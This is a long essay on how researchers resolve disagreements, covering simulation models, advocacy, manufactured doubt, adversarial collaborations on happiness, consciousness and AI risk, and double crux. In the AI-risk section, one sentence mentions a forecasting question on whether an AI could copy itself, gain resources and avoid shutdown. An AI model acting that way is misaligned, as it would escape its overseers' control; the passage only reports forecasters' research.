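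Laboratory evidence is slightly more favorable to Zollman. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with some signs of a similar effect. In one, people searched for high-scoring answers, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was hard. But Frey and Seselja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, argue that we are not yet justified in treating such simulations as information about real science. At present they are more useful for showing that a plausible claim, such as "more communication is always better", has exceptions than for advising a funding agency.

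### Simulated scientists who answer back

Zollman's doctors share trial results, but they cannot object that a colleague's trial was badly run. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation in which scientists exchange arguments. Each of three rival theories is a branching set of 85 arguments, and an argument in one theory may attack an argument in another. The scientists explore the arguments one at a time and discover the attacks as they go. An attacked argument still counts as defended if its own theory contains a defended argument that attacks the attacker. Every so often, the scientists count the defended arguments they know of in each theory and may switch theories if their own has fallen too far behind.

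The scientists work in teams of up to five. Once a week, each has some chance of hearing from or talking to someone in another team, which takes up a day of research. In communities of 30 or more, a higher chance of meeting made everyone more likely to end up with the best theory. In smaller communities it made little difference. Borg and colleagues found no sign of the effect Zollman reported, even when the theories were hard to tell apart. But a weekly meeting is much less contact than Zollman's fully connected doctors had, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other.

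Borg and colleagues also simulated scientists who share everything with other teams except the attacks they have found on their own theory. A lawyer would do the same, as did the seven-year-olds when they competed over the toy zoo. Communities of these scientists chose the best theory clearly less often than honest communities with the same amount of contact, and were only slightly faster. When a team withholds an attack, other teams count too many of the theory's arguments as defended.

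In *An agent-based model of myside bias in scientific debates*, De Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues (2024) simulated communities whose members favour their own side, and these were less successful than unbiased ones. This result is awkward for the idea that bias is useful as long as different people have different biases. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a paper about debates between language models, repeats Mercier and Sperber's version of that idea, in which a group explores a problem more thoroughly if each member argues hard for one view and examines the other members' arguments rigorously. The biased communities in the simulation also tended to be less polarized, so a biased community may look healthier than it is. The bias did less damage when members shared a standard for filtering out weak arguments, and when each view started with the same number of supporters. Both conditions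 seem plausible for a courtroom, but the second is rare in a research field with one dominant school.

### Two advocates and a judge

People arguing in court don't have to want the truth, because somebody else decides the case. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), the economists Milgrom and Roberts asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who care only about the outcome. In their model, the parties can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can check whatever they present.

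Even a single party can hide little from a suspicious judge who knows what evidence exists and what that party would want to hide. If the seller of a used car refuses to show the buyer an inspection report she knows he has, she can assume that it is bad. Competition can make this knowledge unnecessary. Suppose a court has to set damages, and both sides hold all the documents. If the judge is about to award too much, the defendant will produce a document that lowers the figure, and if she is about to award too little, the claimant will produce one that raises it. Even a naive judge can reach the figure that the full evidence supports, because one side or the other will correct her until she does.

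The argument holds only if nobody can forge the documents, the judge understands them, and every possible mistake hurts a party who can prove it. Two manufacturers fighting over a patent may both prefer to keep quiet about the product's danger. Often only one side has the crucial document. In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared questioning by the opposing parties with questioning by a neutral judge. The judge uncovered more when one side knew nothing of what the other was hiding, but the parties uncovered more when that side had a hint.

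In a 1999 paper called *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole considered who would look for evidence. Suppose a town can build a bridge at its northern end, at its southern end, or not at all. For each site, a search for supporting evidence has an even chance of finding some, and if evidence turns up for both, the town builds nothing. The town can't see how hard an investigator works, so it pays him a bonus only if his findings lead to a bridge. Once he has found evidence for the northern site, he has good reason to stop, because searching for evidence for the southern site would have an even chance of losing him the bonus.

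Now suppose the town hires two advocates and pays each a bonus if it builds at his site. If both search, each has a one in four chance of being the only one to find anything. A bonus of more than four times the cost of a search therefore keeps both searching, and the town hears about both sites. It gets more information from two biased people than from one neutral person, because the neutral person's pay gave him a reason to stop early.

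The result depends on paying people based on the decision rather than the evidence. If the town could pay for each piece of sound evidence, one investigator would search for evidence on both sides. Scientists who get credit for a careful study whatever the result are already rewarded this way, so the case for advocates is weaker in research than in court. Advocates also have a motive to hide evidence against their own side, and the town then depends on the other advocate to find it.

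Both models also assume the judge weighs the evidence and doesn't just count points. In some American debating competitions, an argument the other team leaves unanswered counts as conceded. Debaters have responded by talking so fast that their opponents cannot answer everything. A critic who publishes ten trivial objections to a rival's paper can benefit in the same way if readers notice that only six got a reply. Each objection may be fair, but together they take up time everyone needed for a more important one.

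### Doubt for sale

A party that expects to lose on the evidence may still gain by keeping the argument going. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer and publicized disagreements among scientists, while keeping its own damaging findings private. Its critics could not reveal findings they had never seen, so the competition that Milgrom and Roberts describe could not work. This changed in the 1990s, when lawsuits forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of documents.

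People can manufacture doubt using only accurate data. Suppose a new drug cures 60 per cent of patients and the old one cures 50 per cent. If twenty hospitals each give the new drug to ten patients, on average about three hospitals will see fewer than five patients recover. The maker of the old drug can advertise those three studies and leave out the other seventeen. A single study of 200 patients would give the maker no set of results to choose from, and would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of showing a cure rate below half.

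James Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner added a propagandist of this kind to Zollman's network. They found that the scientists could settle on the right answer while policymakers, who heard from both the scientists and the propagandist, became confident of the wrong one. When a propagandist is involved, keeping people apart is bad advice, because honest results can outweigh the selected ones only if they reach the same people. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Bennett Holman and Bruner in which better connected communities did better when some members only wanted to spread their own view.

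### Who does the work of changing their mind?

Even two people who want the truth can let each other down. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) models a debate as a process of elimination. If the debate is about three claims, each true or false, there are eight possible positions. The argument "the river will flood, so the town needs a wall" rules out every position on which the river will flood and the town needs no wall. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the remaining position that requires changing the fewest opinions.

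Each debater's payoff is

*u* = *wv* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs she has at the end, *d* is the number of times she changed her mind about a claim, and *w* is how much she cares about truth. If *w* is 4, a new true belief is worth up to four changes of mind.

A bold debater might argue from things she believes to a conclusion she rejects. This exposes conflicts among her own beliefs, so it eliminates false positions quickly but keeps forcing her to change her mind. A more cautious debater argues from things he believes to a conclusion his partner accepts, so he has to rethink his views only if he had rejected that conclusion. Debaters can also refuse to take part.

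Handfield and colleagues looked for pairs of strategies that neither debater would want to change alone. For debates of moderate length, they found the following:

| How much the debaters care about truth (*w*) | A stable outcome | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both refuse to debate | Both would be better off debating |
| 4.5 | One is bold, the other cautious | The cautious one leaves most of the mind-changing to the other |
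| 9.5 | Both are bold | Nothing |

Refusing to debate is also stable in the lower two rows, because neither person can debate without the other. So two people who would gain a great deal from arguing may never start.

Caring more about truth usually helps, but not always. For some values of *w*, no fixed pair of strategies is stable, and each debater has to vary her approach at random. This mixture is stable only if each debater's choices give the other no reason to prefer one approach over another. When the debaters care more about truth, they must use the helpful strategies less often to keep that balance, and the pair ends up with fewer true beliefs. This is the least convincing of the results, because real people are unlikely to randomize so exactly.

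The possibility of mistakes matters more in practice. In the basic model every argument is valid, so the true position always survives. If debaters sometimes accept a bad argument, they may permanently rule out the truth. In a long debate, bold arguers who never stop can then do worse than cautious ones who reach a stalemate, and refusing to debate becomes the best choice in a much wider range of cases. The model does not allow debaters to reopen a question when they discover a mistake, as real debaters can.

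Handfield and colleagues got these results from calculation and simulation, and did not test them on people. They also measured how far the two debaters' payoffs rise and fall together. The measure was positive wherever they could calculate it, so the debate was not a zero-sum contest. Both debaters could gain by cooperating, even when each wanted the other to do more of the mind-changing.

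## What happens when opponents design a test together?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who hold rival views design a test together and agree beforehand on what its results would mean and which results would change each side's mind. Usually, one side publishes a study, the other publishes a criticism, the first replies, and both go on collecting data in their own way.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method "adversarial collaboration", though others had used it before him. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez published experiments they had designed together to find out why their earlier studies of goal-setting conflicted. They traced much of the conflict to the instructions. Erez had curtly told people their goal, while Latham had also explained the reason for it.

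Alignment Forum's *Adversarial collaboration* summarizes a dispute in which Kahneman tried the method with Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about a well-known puzzle in which people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Many judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda. Hertwig thought many of them took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "friends and colleagues", in which case they had made no mistake.

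Their project shows the usual steps:

1. The opponents agree on what they disagree about. Here it was whether the mistake would survive a clearer question.
2. Each writes down what he expects. Hertwig predicted that the mistake would disappear if the question said "who are feminists" or "and are feminists". Kahneman agreed about "who are" but not about "and are".
3. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The psychologist Barbara Mellers took this role.
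4. They fix the design and the analysis before they see the data, so that neither can pick whichever version favours him.
5. They publish together whatever they find, and may add separate interpretations.

Hertwig had also claimed that people stop making the mistake when asked about numbers of women instead of probabilities. The experiments, published in 2001, showed that this change alone was not enough. But the mistake did disappear with his wordings once the researchers removed some unrelated items from the list. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently.

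Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues made the general case for the method in *Keep your enemies close* (2022). Many researchers now preregister their studies, publishing their plans before they collect data. This stops them from changing the analysis afterwards, but they can still choose a definition that protects their theory. Suppose one psychologist thinks conservatives are more prejudiced than liberals and measures attitudes to groups that conservatives tend to dislike. Her opponent measures attitudes to groups that liberals tend to dislike. Even if both preregister and are honest, each will find what they expected. If they work together, they have to agree on a list of groups first.

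Clark and Tetlock also complain that scholars do "performative research to score points" while contradictory claims stand for decades. They want journals to build adversarial collaboration into peer review, because few researchers volunteer for it. Their Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania helps opponents who do volunteer. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) blames the reluctance partly on a career system that rewards novelty and discourages scientists from publishing null results. Opponents have a strong motive to insist on what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations* (2025), Mayo welcomed the American Scientist article because it draws on this idea.

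### Does money stop making people happier?

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt worried for much of it. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected about 1.7 million ratings.

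In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) looked for an explanation that would fit both results. The two opponents began with concessions. Kahneman accepted that Killingsworth's scale was more sensitive and that average happiness rises by about the same amount each time income doubles. Killingsworth accepted that the levelling off was a real pattern that a good study should reproduce.

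They then guessed that it was real only for an unhappy minority. To test this, they split the incomes in Killingsworth's data at $100,000, roughly Kahneman and Deaton's threshold adjusted for inflation. Within each income bracket, they ranked people from least to most happy. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at the lower ranks.

| Rank in happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
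|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile, the slope fell by more than four fifths, and the remaining slope could be due to chance. At the 30th percentile, it hardly changed. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which nobody had expected. The two bends roughly cancelled out in the average, so Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

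Kahneman and Deaton had reached the wrong conclusion because their questions didn't distinguish happy people from even happier ones. Suppose three people rate their happiness at 40, 70 and 80 out of 100, and three people with a higher income rate theirs at 40, 73 and 85. The average rises from about 63 to 66. But if everyone above 50 answers yes to "Were you happy yesterday?", two of the three people in each group say yes, and happiness seems to have levelled off. The joint paper compares such questions to a test for dementia. Most healthy people get full marks on that test, so it can't show who has the sharpest mind. Kahneman and Deaton could have drawn the right conclusion if they had called their scale a measure of unhappiness.

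Kahneman had to admit that he had overstated the levelling off, and Killingsworth that he had missed it. The overall difference was small, with median happiness only about five points out of 100 higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The data also compare different people, so they don't show how a pay rise affects anyone's happiness. Deaton took no part, and the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.

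The paper's subtitle is "A conflict resolved", but other researchers have reopened the question. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Ruben Arslan (2024) pointed out that Killingsworth and Kahneman took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the data. They also fitted a separate line on each side of the threshold without making the lines meet, so their model lets the happiness of unhappy people jump at $100,000, which makes little sense. When Arslan made the lines meet, the change in slope was no longer significant. When he let the data determine the shape, a straight line did about as well as a curve, and any levelling off came only above $200,000, where there were few people. Bennedsen (2024) argues for a plateau at around $200,000.

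Arslan called the joint account "conciliatory, but only thinly linked to the presented statistical evidence". Collaboration between opponents risks this because an explanation on which both sides were partly right appeals to both, so neither has much reason to attack it. The collaborators also reanalyzed one side's old data. A new sample might have provided a check, but without one, people outside the collaboration had to do the checking.

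### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium collected a large amount of new data to test two theories of what happens in the brain when a person consciously sees something. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, the brain suddenly amplifies the visual information and broadcasts it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important in this network. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and supporters expect to find this network mainly at the back of the cortex.

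Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on where the theories' predictions differed and what would count as a failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions...* before the results were announced. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

They recruited 256 people and showed them faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Of these, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 sat in a machine that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Participants watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object. In each block of trials, half the pictures belonged to categories that didn't matter for the task, which helped the researchers separate seeing a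 picture from responding to it.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, under the title *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person is seeing? | Best from the back, and adding the prefrontal cortex doesn't help | From the prefrontal cortex too | They could tell faces from objects in both places, but could reliably tell which way a face was turned only at the back |
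| How does the brain keep up an experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration, and none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Areas at the back and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting link at the back, and a brief prefrontal link only on a measure that was not part of the agreed test |

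The workspace theory's worst result was the absence of a second burst at the prefrontal electrodes. When the picture vanished, people's experience changed from a face to a blank screen, and the workspace should have registered the change. Faulty instruments don't explain this, because ten electrodes in visual areas recorded both bursts, and the prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

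The worst result for integrated information theory was the missing link between areas at the back of the brain, since the theory ties consciousness to how a network is connected. This failure is less clear-cut because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the theory's success on duration was narrow. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active for as long as the face was shown, and information about which way the face was turned faded after half a second, although people could still see it.

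Neither camp gave up its theory. In replies that accompanied the results, supporters of integrated information theory took them as evidence that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness, and attributed the missing link to the small number of electrodes. Supporters of the workspace theory stressed that the prefrontal cortex had briefly carried information even about irrelevant pictures. They questioned whether people were still paying attention to the pictures when the pictures vanished. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

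People outside the project were less restrained. After the first results came out in June 2023, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, conceded a bet he had made with Chalmers 25 years earlier that science would by then have found a clear neural signature of consciousness. Nautilus connects the concession to Cogitate's findings. A few months later, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their objections was that the experiment had not tested the core of the theory, which made news of the theory's successes misleading. In a 2025 article for PsyPost, the philosopher Tim Bayne described 2023 as a low point in an already bitter debate.

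By late 2026 the question was still open. The October 2026 paper *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about measurement, because several theories predict activity in the same parts of the brain, and finding it there doesn't distinguish between them. Critics can rerun the analysis using a public set of the consortium's magnetic and electrical recordings, described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026). Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published a plan for new tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

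### Why do forecasters disagree about AI?

Some opponents can't run a decisive experiment because their disagreement is about the distant future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments.

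In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum, summarized each other's views and talked in pairs by video, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

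| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so they did not move together in either direction. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 was released, just before the project started. Those three changes should be credited to the news rather than to their opponents.

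Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since both groups could summarize the other's arguments well. Another possibility was that they expected different things in the next few years. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would then change people's forecasts. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and thinks some warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing by 2030. If it appeared, she would move to 3.37 per cent, and if it didn't, to 0.41 per cent. Her present forecast is the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

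0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.

She would learn about 5 to 10 per cent as much from the answer to a question like this as from being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a crux this informative, but the best ones for sceptics mostly differed from those for worried participants. One of the best questions for bringing the two groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

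More of the disagreement was about timing. The median participant in each group thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically useful thinking. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction or AI halving the population, over the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40 per cent. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

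These dates reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Like Malthus and Ricardo, the groups disagreed about how much weight to give each kind of evidence. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though it could also be simple deference to peers.

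These forecasts show what 22 carefully chosen people thought in the spring of 2023, before several years of rapid AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group had expected. The experts were closer, but this is weak evidence about which group was closer on extinction.

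In the Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in May and June 2026 gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, so superforecasters are not always less worried about AI than experts are. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. We can't tell from these figures whether the 2023 gap has narrowed, because the newer survey asked different people about a different event.

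### Who changed their minds?

| Dispute | Who moved | What people learned | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and happiness | Killingsworth and Kahneman both did | Yes-or-no questions had hidden differences among happy people | Whether happiness levels off for anyone, and at what income |
| Consciousness | Neither camp gave up its theory | Each theory had led its supporters to a prediction that failed | Whether either theory is right |
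| AI risk | The worried group a little, partly because of the news | Misunderstanding and short-term expectations explain little of the gap | Nearly all of the gap |

The opponents changed their views most when the disputed claim was narrow and the data already existed. Killingsworth and Kahneman could examine the same ratings. The theories of consciousness each have a mathematical or computational core that nobody can yet test directly, so the experiment tested claims about where in the brain to look. The forecasters had no data that could settle their main question, because the answer may not be known until 2100.

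Three cases are too few to show what usually happens. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) identified 18 adversarial collaborations and contacted the 87 people involved. They heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated. One participant thought people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

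Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side, while five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. This could be because people interpret results in their own favour, or because the results really were mixed. An arbiter who had overseen several projects took the second view, and said that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. In a lecture also called *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman was blunter: "People don't change their minds." (A year or so later he put his name to a paper that corrected his own best-known finding about money.)

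Nobody knows how often such projects finish. Of the 18 that Isch and colleagues found, 17 had led to a joint paper or were close to one. In the remaining one, the opponents gave up and published separately. But the researchers searched mainly for publications, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered them, so this success rate covers only projects that left some record.

### Cost, willing opponents and elastic theories

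Most of the participants found adversarial collaboration harder than their other work, largely because they had to argue over every choice of method. Some thought that arguing early saved trouble later, when reviewers and critics read the paper. None rated the result as worse than their usual work, and most thought it better, but they were judging their own research. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only with the right opponent or question. Among the arbiters, one stopped meetings when tempers rose, some negotiated with the two sides in separate emails, and another analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have tried using AI to help, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

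Time and expense are a more serious objection for large experiments. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that each project takes years and millions of dollars and compares only a few theories, while the field has more than two dozen. Even 24 theories can be paired in 276 ways. The method therefore suits disputes that are very important or that cheap studies can settle, but a field can't use it as its main way of testing theories.

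A researcher who suspects that her theory will fail has good reason to decline to join a joint test, so the theories that most need this kind of test may never get one. Isch and colleagues suggest inviting a theory's less prominent supporters, who have less to lose. Selection also affects what the finished projects can show. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people partly for being collaborative, and they still hardly converged, so a random sample of sceptics and worried people would probably have converged no more. Selection weakens the evidence from surveys of participants, because people who enjoyed the experience are more likely to have finished and replied.

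The hardest objection is that supporters can adjust a theory to fit any result. Ferrante and colleagues concede that theorists could respond to unfavorable data by changing which part of the brain their theory points to while keeping its core. Like the changes Lakatos's pupils make, this may be an improvement or an excuse. Written predictions can't prevent such changes, but they let everyone see them.

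Looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can make the problem worse. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from INTREPID, another collaboration on theories of consciousness, explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to make a prediction about someone else's experiment. The theory's supporters then have little confidence in the prediction and lose little if it fails. The experiment may also end up testing something that isn't central to the theory.

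INTREPID's researchers plan to allow for this by using the laws of probability to compare the theories, as described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026). Suppose supporters of theory A give a certain result a 90 per cent chance, and supporters of theory B, who are not sure what their theory implies, give it 50 per cent. If the result occurs, the odds on A against B are multiplied by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A's supporters risk more on a single experiment than they can gain, which gives them a reason to stay vague. But if A's confident predictions come true in five independent experiments, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8⁵, or about 19, even though no result has refuted B.

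## How should researchers argue?

Few opponents use adversarial collaboration, in which they design an experiment together, because it takes years and needs a question that data can answer. Most argue only in conversations, seminars or papers. Philosophers and bloggers have proposed ways to improve these exchanges, but each proposal suits only some disagreements, so it helps to start with what people are doing when they disagree.

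In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander sorted disagreements in this way. The table applies his main categories to a plan to lower a town's speed limit to 20 miles an hour.

| What people are doing | Example |
|---|---|
| Arguing about the argument | "The council never listens to drivers." |
| Shaming | "Only someone who hates children would oppose this." |
| Scoring a quick point | "If slower is safer, why not ban cars?" |
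| Citing a single fact or study | "Accidents fell when the next town did it." |
| Inventing an impossible standard | "You can't prove it would save even one life here." |
| Disputing a definition | "This is a war on motorists." |
| Clarifying | "Does the plan include the ring road?" |
| Surveying the evidence | "Most of the good studies found fewer injuries." |
| Fixing exactly what is in dispute | "Would it cut serious injuries by a tenth within three years?" |
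| Falling back on a general outlook | "Rules like this usually do more harm than good." |

Alexander thinks most online argument is shaming, meant to show bystanders which opinions are respectable, so telling people that an insult doesn't refute anything won't help. He recommends talking in private, where there is nobody to impress. People who reach the last row still seldom agree, because their outlooks come from hundreds of past cases, but he thinks they usually come to respect each other. These are his impressions, and he did not count anything. The categories are still useful, because a method for settling facts won't help someone whose opponent is playing to an audience.

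### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California organization that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people to identify exactly what is in dispute by looking for a double crux. If giving up one belief would change your mind about another, the first belief is a crux for the second. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about, where settling it could change either person's mind about their original dispute.

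Duncan Sabien explains in *Double Crux* that someone who wants to win has a motive to hide his real crux, perhaps among eleven supporting points, so that his opponent wastes time on the other ten. But because each person knows his own beliefs better than his opponent does, two people who both want the truth can save a lot of effort by telling each other which points to challenge.

Suppose two teachers, Mira and Joel, disagree about school uniforms, one of Sabien's own examples. They could follow his steps like this:

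1. They find a disagreement. Mira thinks schools should have uniforms and Joel thinks they shouldn't.
2. They make it specific. The question becomes whether their own school should require uniforms from next September.
3. They look for cruxes. Mira thinks uniforms look smart and reduce bullying. She would still want them if they looked dreadful, but not if they had no effect on bullying. Joel dislikes the cost and the loss of choice, but he would accept both if bullying fell by a fifth. He doubts that it would. Their double crux is whether uniforms would cut bullying at the school by at least a fifth.
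4. They imagine finding out. Joel pictures the fall in bullying and notices that he would still object if poor families had to buy the uniforms. Mira agrees that the school should pay.
5. They repeat the process until they reach something they can check, such as what happened to bullying at similar schools that introduced uniforms.

Sabien counts this as success even before anyone looks up the answer, because Mira and Joel now agree on what should follow from it.

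Probabilities can help test whether a crux is genuine. Suppose Mira is 90 per cent sure that the school should have uniforms but only 60 per cent sure that they would cut bullying by a fifth. If she would give up uniforms without that effect, she should be at most 60 per cent sure that the school should have them. Either she is overconfident about uniforms, or she has other reasons for wanting them and bullying isn't her crux.

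Many considered opinions have no crux. A dozen arguments, none of them decisive, may lead someone to doubt that God exists, and giving up any one would hardly change her mind. Even when both people in a disagreement have cruxes, they may have different ones, as the forecasters who disagreed about AI risk mostly did.

### Does double crux work?

Sabien says that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and the informal evidence is thin. CFAR asked 124 workshop participants to try it in pairs for about twenty minutes. Forty-nine per cent said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation 8.1 out of 10 on average, but those who hadn't found one still gave it 7.6. The benefit may therefore come mostly from a patient conversation with someone who is also trying to understand. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on reasoning, and nobody checked whether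 their beliefs became more accurate.

In another workshop, the instructors taught double crux to half the participants and general principles of good discussion to the rest. The instructors thought the double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and this may have been the part of the training that helped.

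Alexander praised double crux in 2018 as a way to stop arguments from spreading into endless side issues. In a later post, *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, he explains why he turns down every request to fund a tool for improving debate. Many of these tools are argument maps, which break an argument into premises and conclusions so that people can find the false one. He thinks arguments rarely depend on a false factual claim, and that most people who lose an argument carry on with other reasons.

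His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepts it, they can't tell whether a particular lockdown was a bad idea until they also estimate how large the harm was and what the lockdown achieved, and decide how to weigh one against the other. Someone may also oppose lockdowns as a violation of civil rights, whatever their harms and benefits. Radboud University's *New publication on how to move beyond epistemic battles* describes a similar problem in three COVID disputes, about empirical evidence, expertise and model projections. The disputes became deadlocked because people disagreed about which kinds of knowledge were good enough to guide policy.

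Alexander also doubts that anyone would use the tools. People enjoy taking potshots at opponents online, but few go looking for a long, careful argument. This objection is stronger against an app that needs thousands of users than against a method two colleagues can try on paper. His point about facts applies to both. Mira and Joel could agree on a test because they both cared more about bullying than about anything else at stake. If Joel had thought schools have no right to tell children what to wear, no survey of bullying would have changed his mind.

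### Twenty hours or several years

People may also give up on a good conversation because they expect it to work too quickly. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, makes this point in *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, whose title refers to the film in which a boy becomes a karate expert during a short training sequence. Telling someone why they are wrong feels as though it should take five minutes. In Arnold's experience, two people can try sincerely for 20 hours and still feel that the other is missing the point, and deep disagreements commonly take years to resolve.

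He suggests several reasons. A complicated view may take 30 hours to explain, and people rarely set aside more than four at a time. Someone may understand an idea at once but believe it only after a year of noticing examples. If the first person to explain it does so badly, the listener may dismiss everyone who mentions it later. People also find it hard to accept an idea while all their friends reject it.

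Arnold draws on his own experience, mostly with people who like to argue. He isn't sure he has seen any years-long disagreement resolve completely, though he has seen people change their minds in important ways. His own team argued for about a year over the design of their website, and sometimes resolved an issue by finding a third option. Some readers replied that disagreements last so long because people gain nothing by resolving them, or go about it badly. Arnold accepts that most people hardly try. If the readers are right, practice might shorten disagreements, but nobody has measured by how much.

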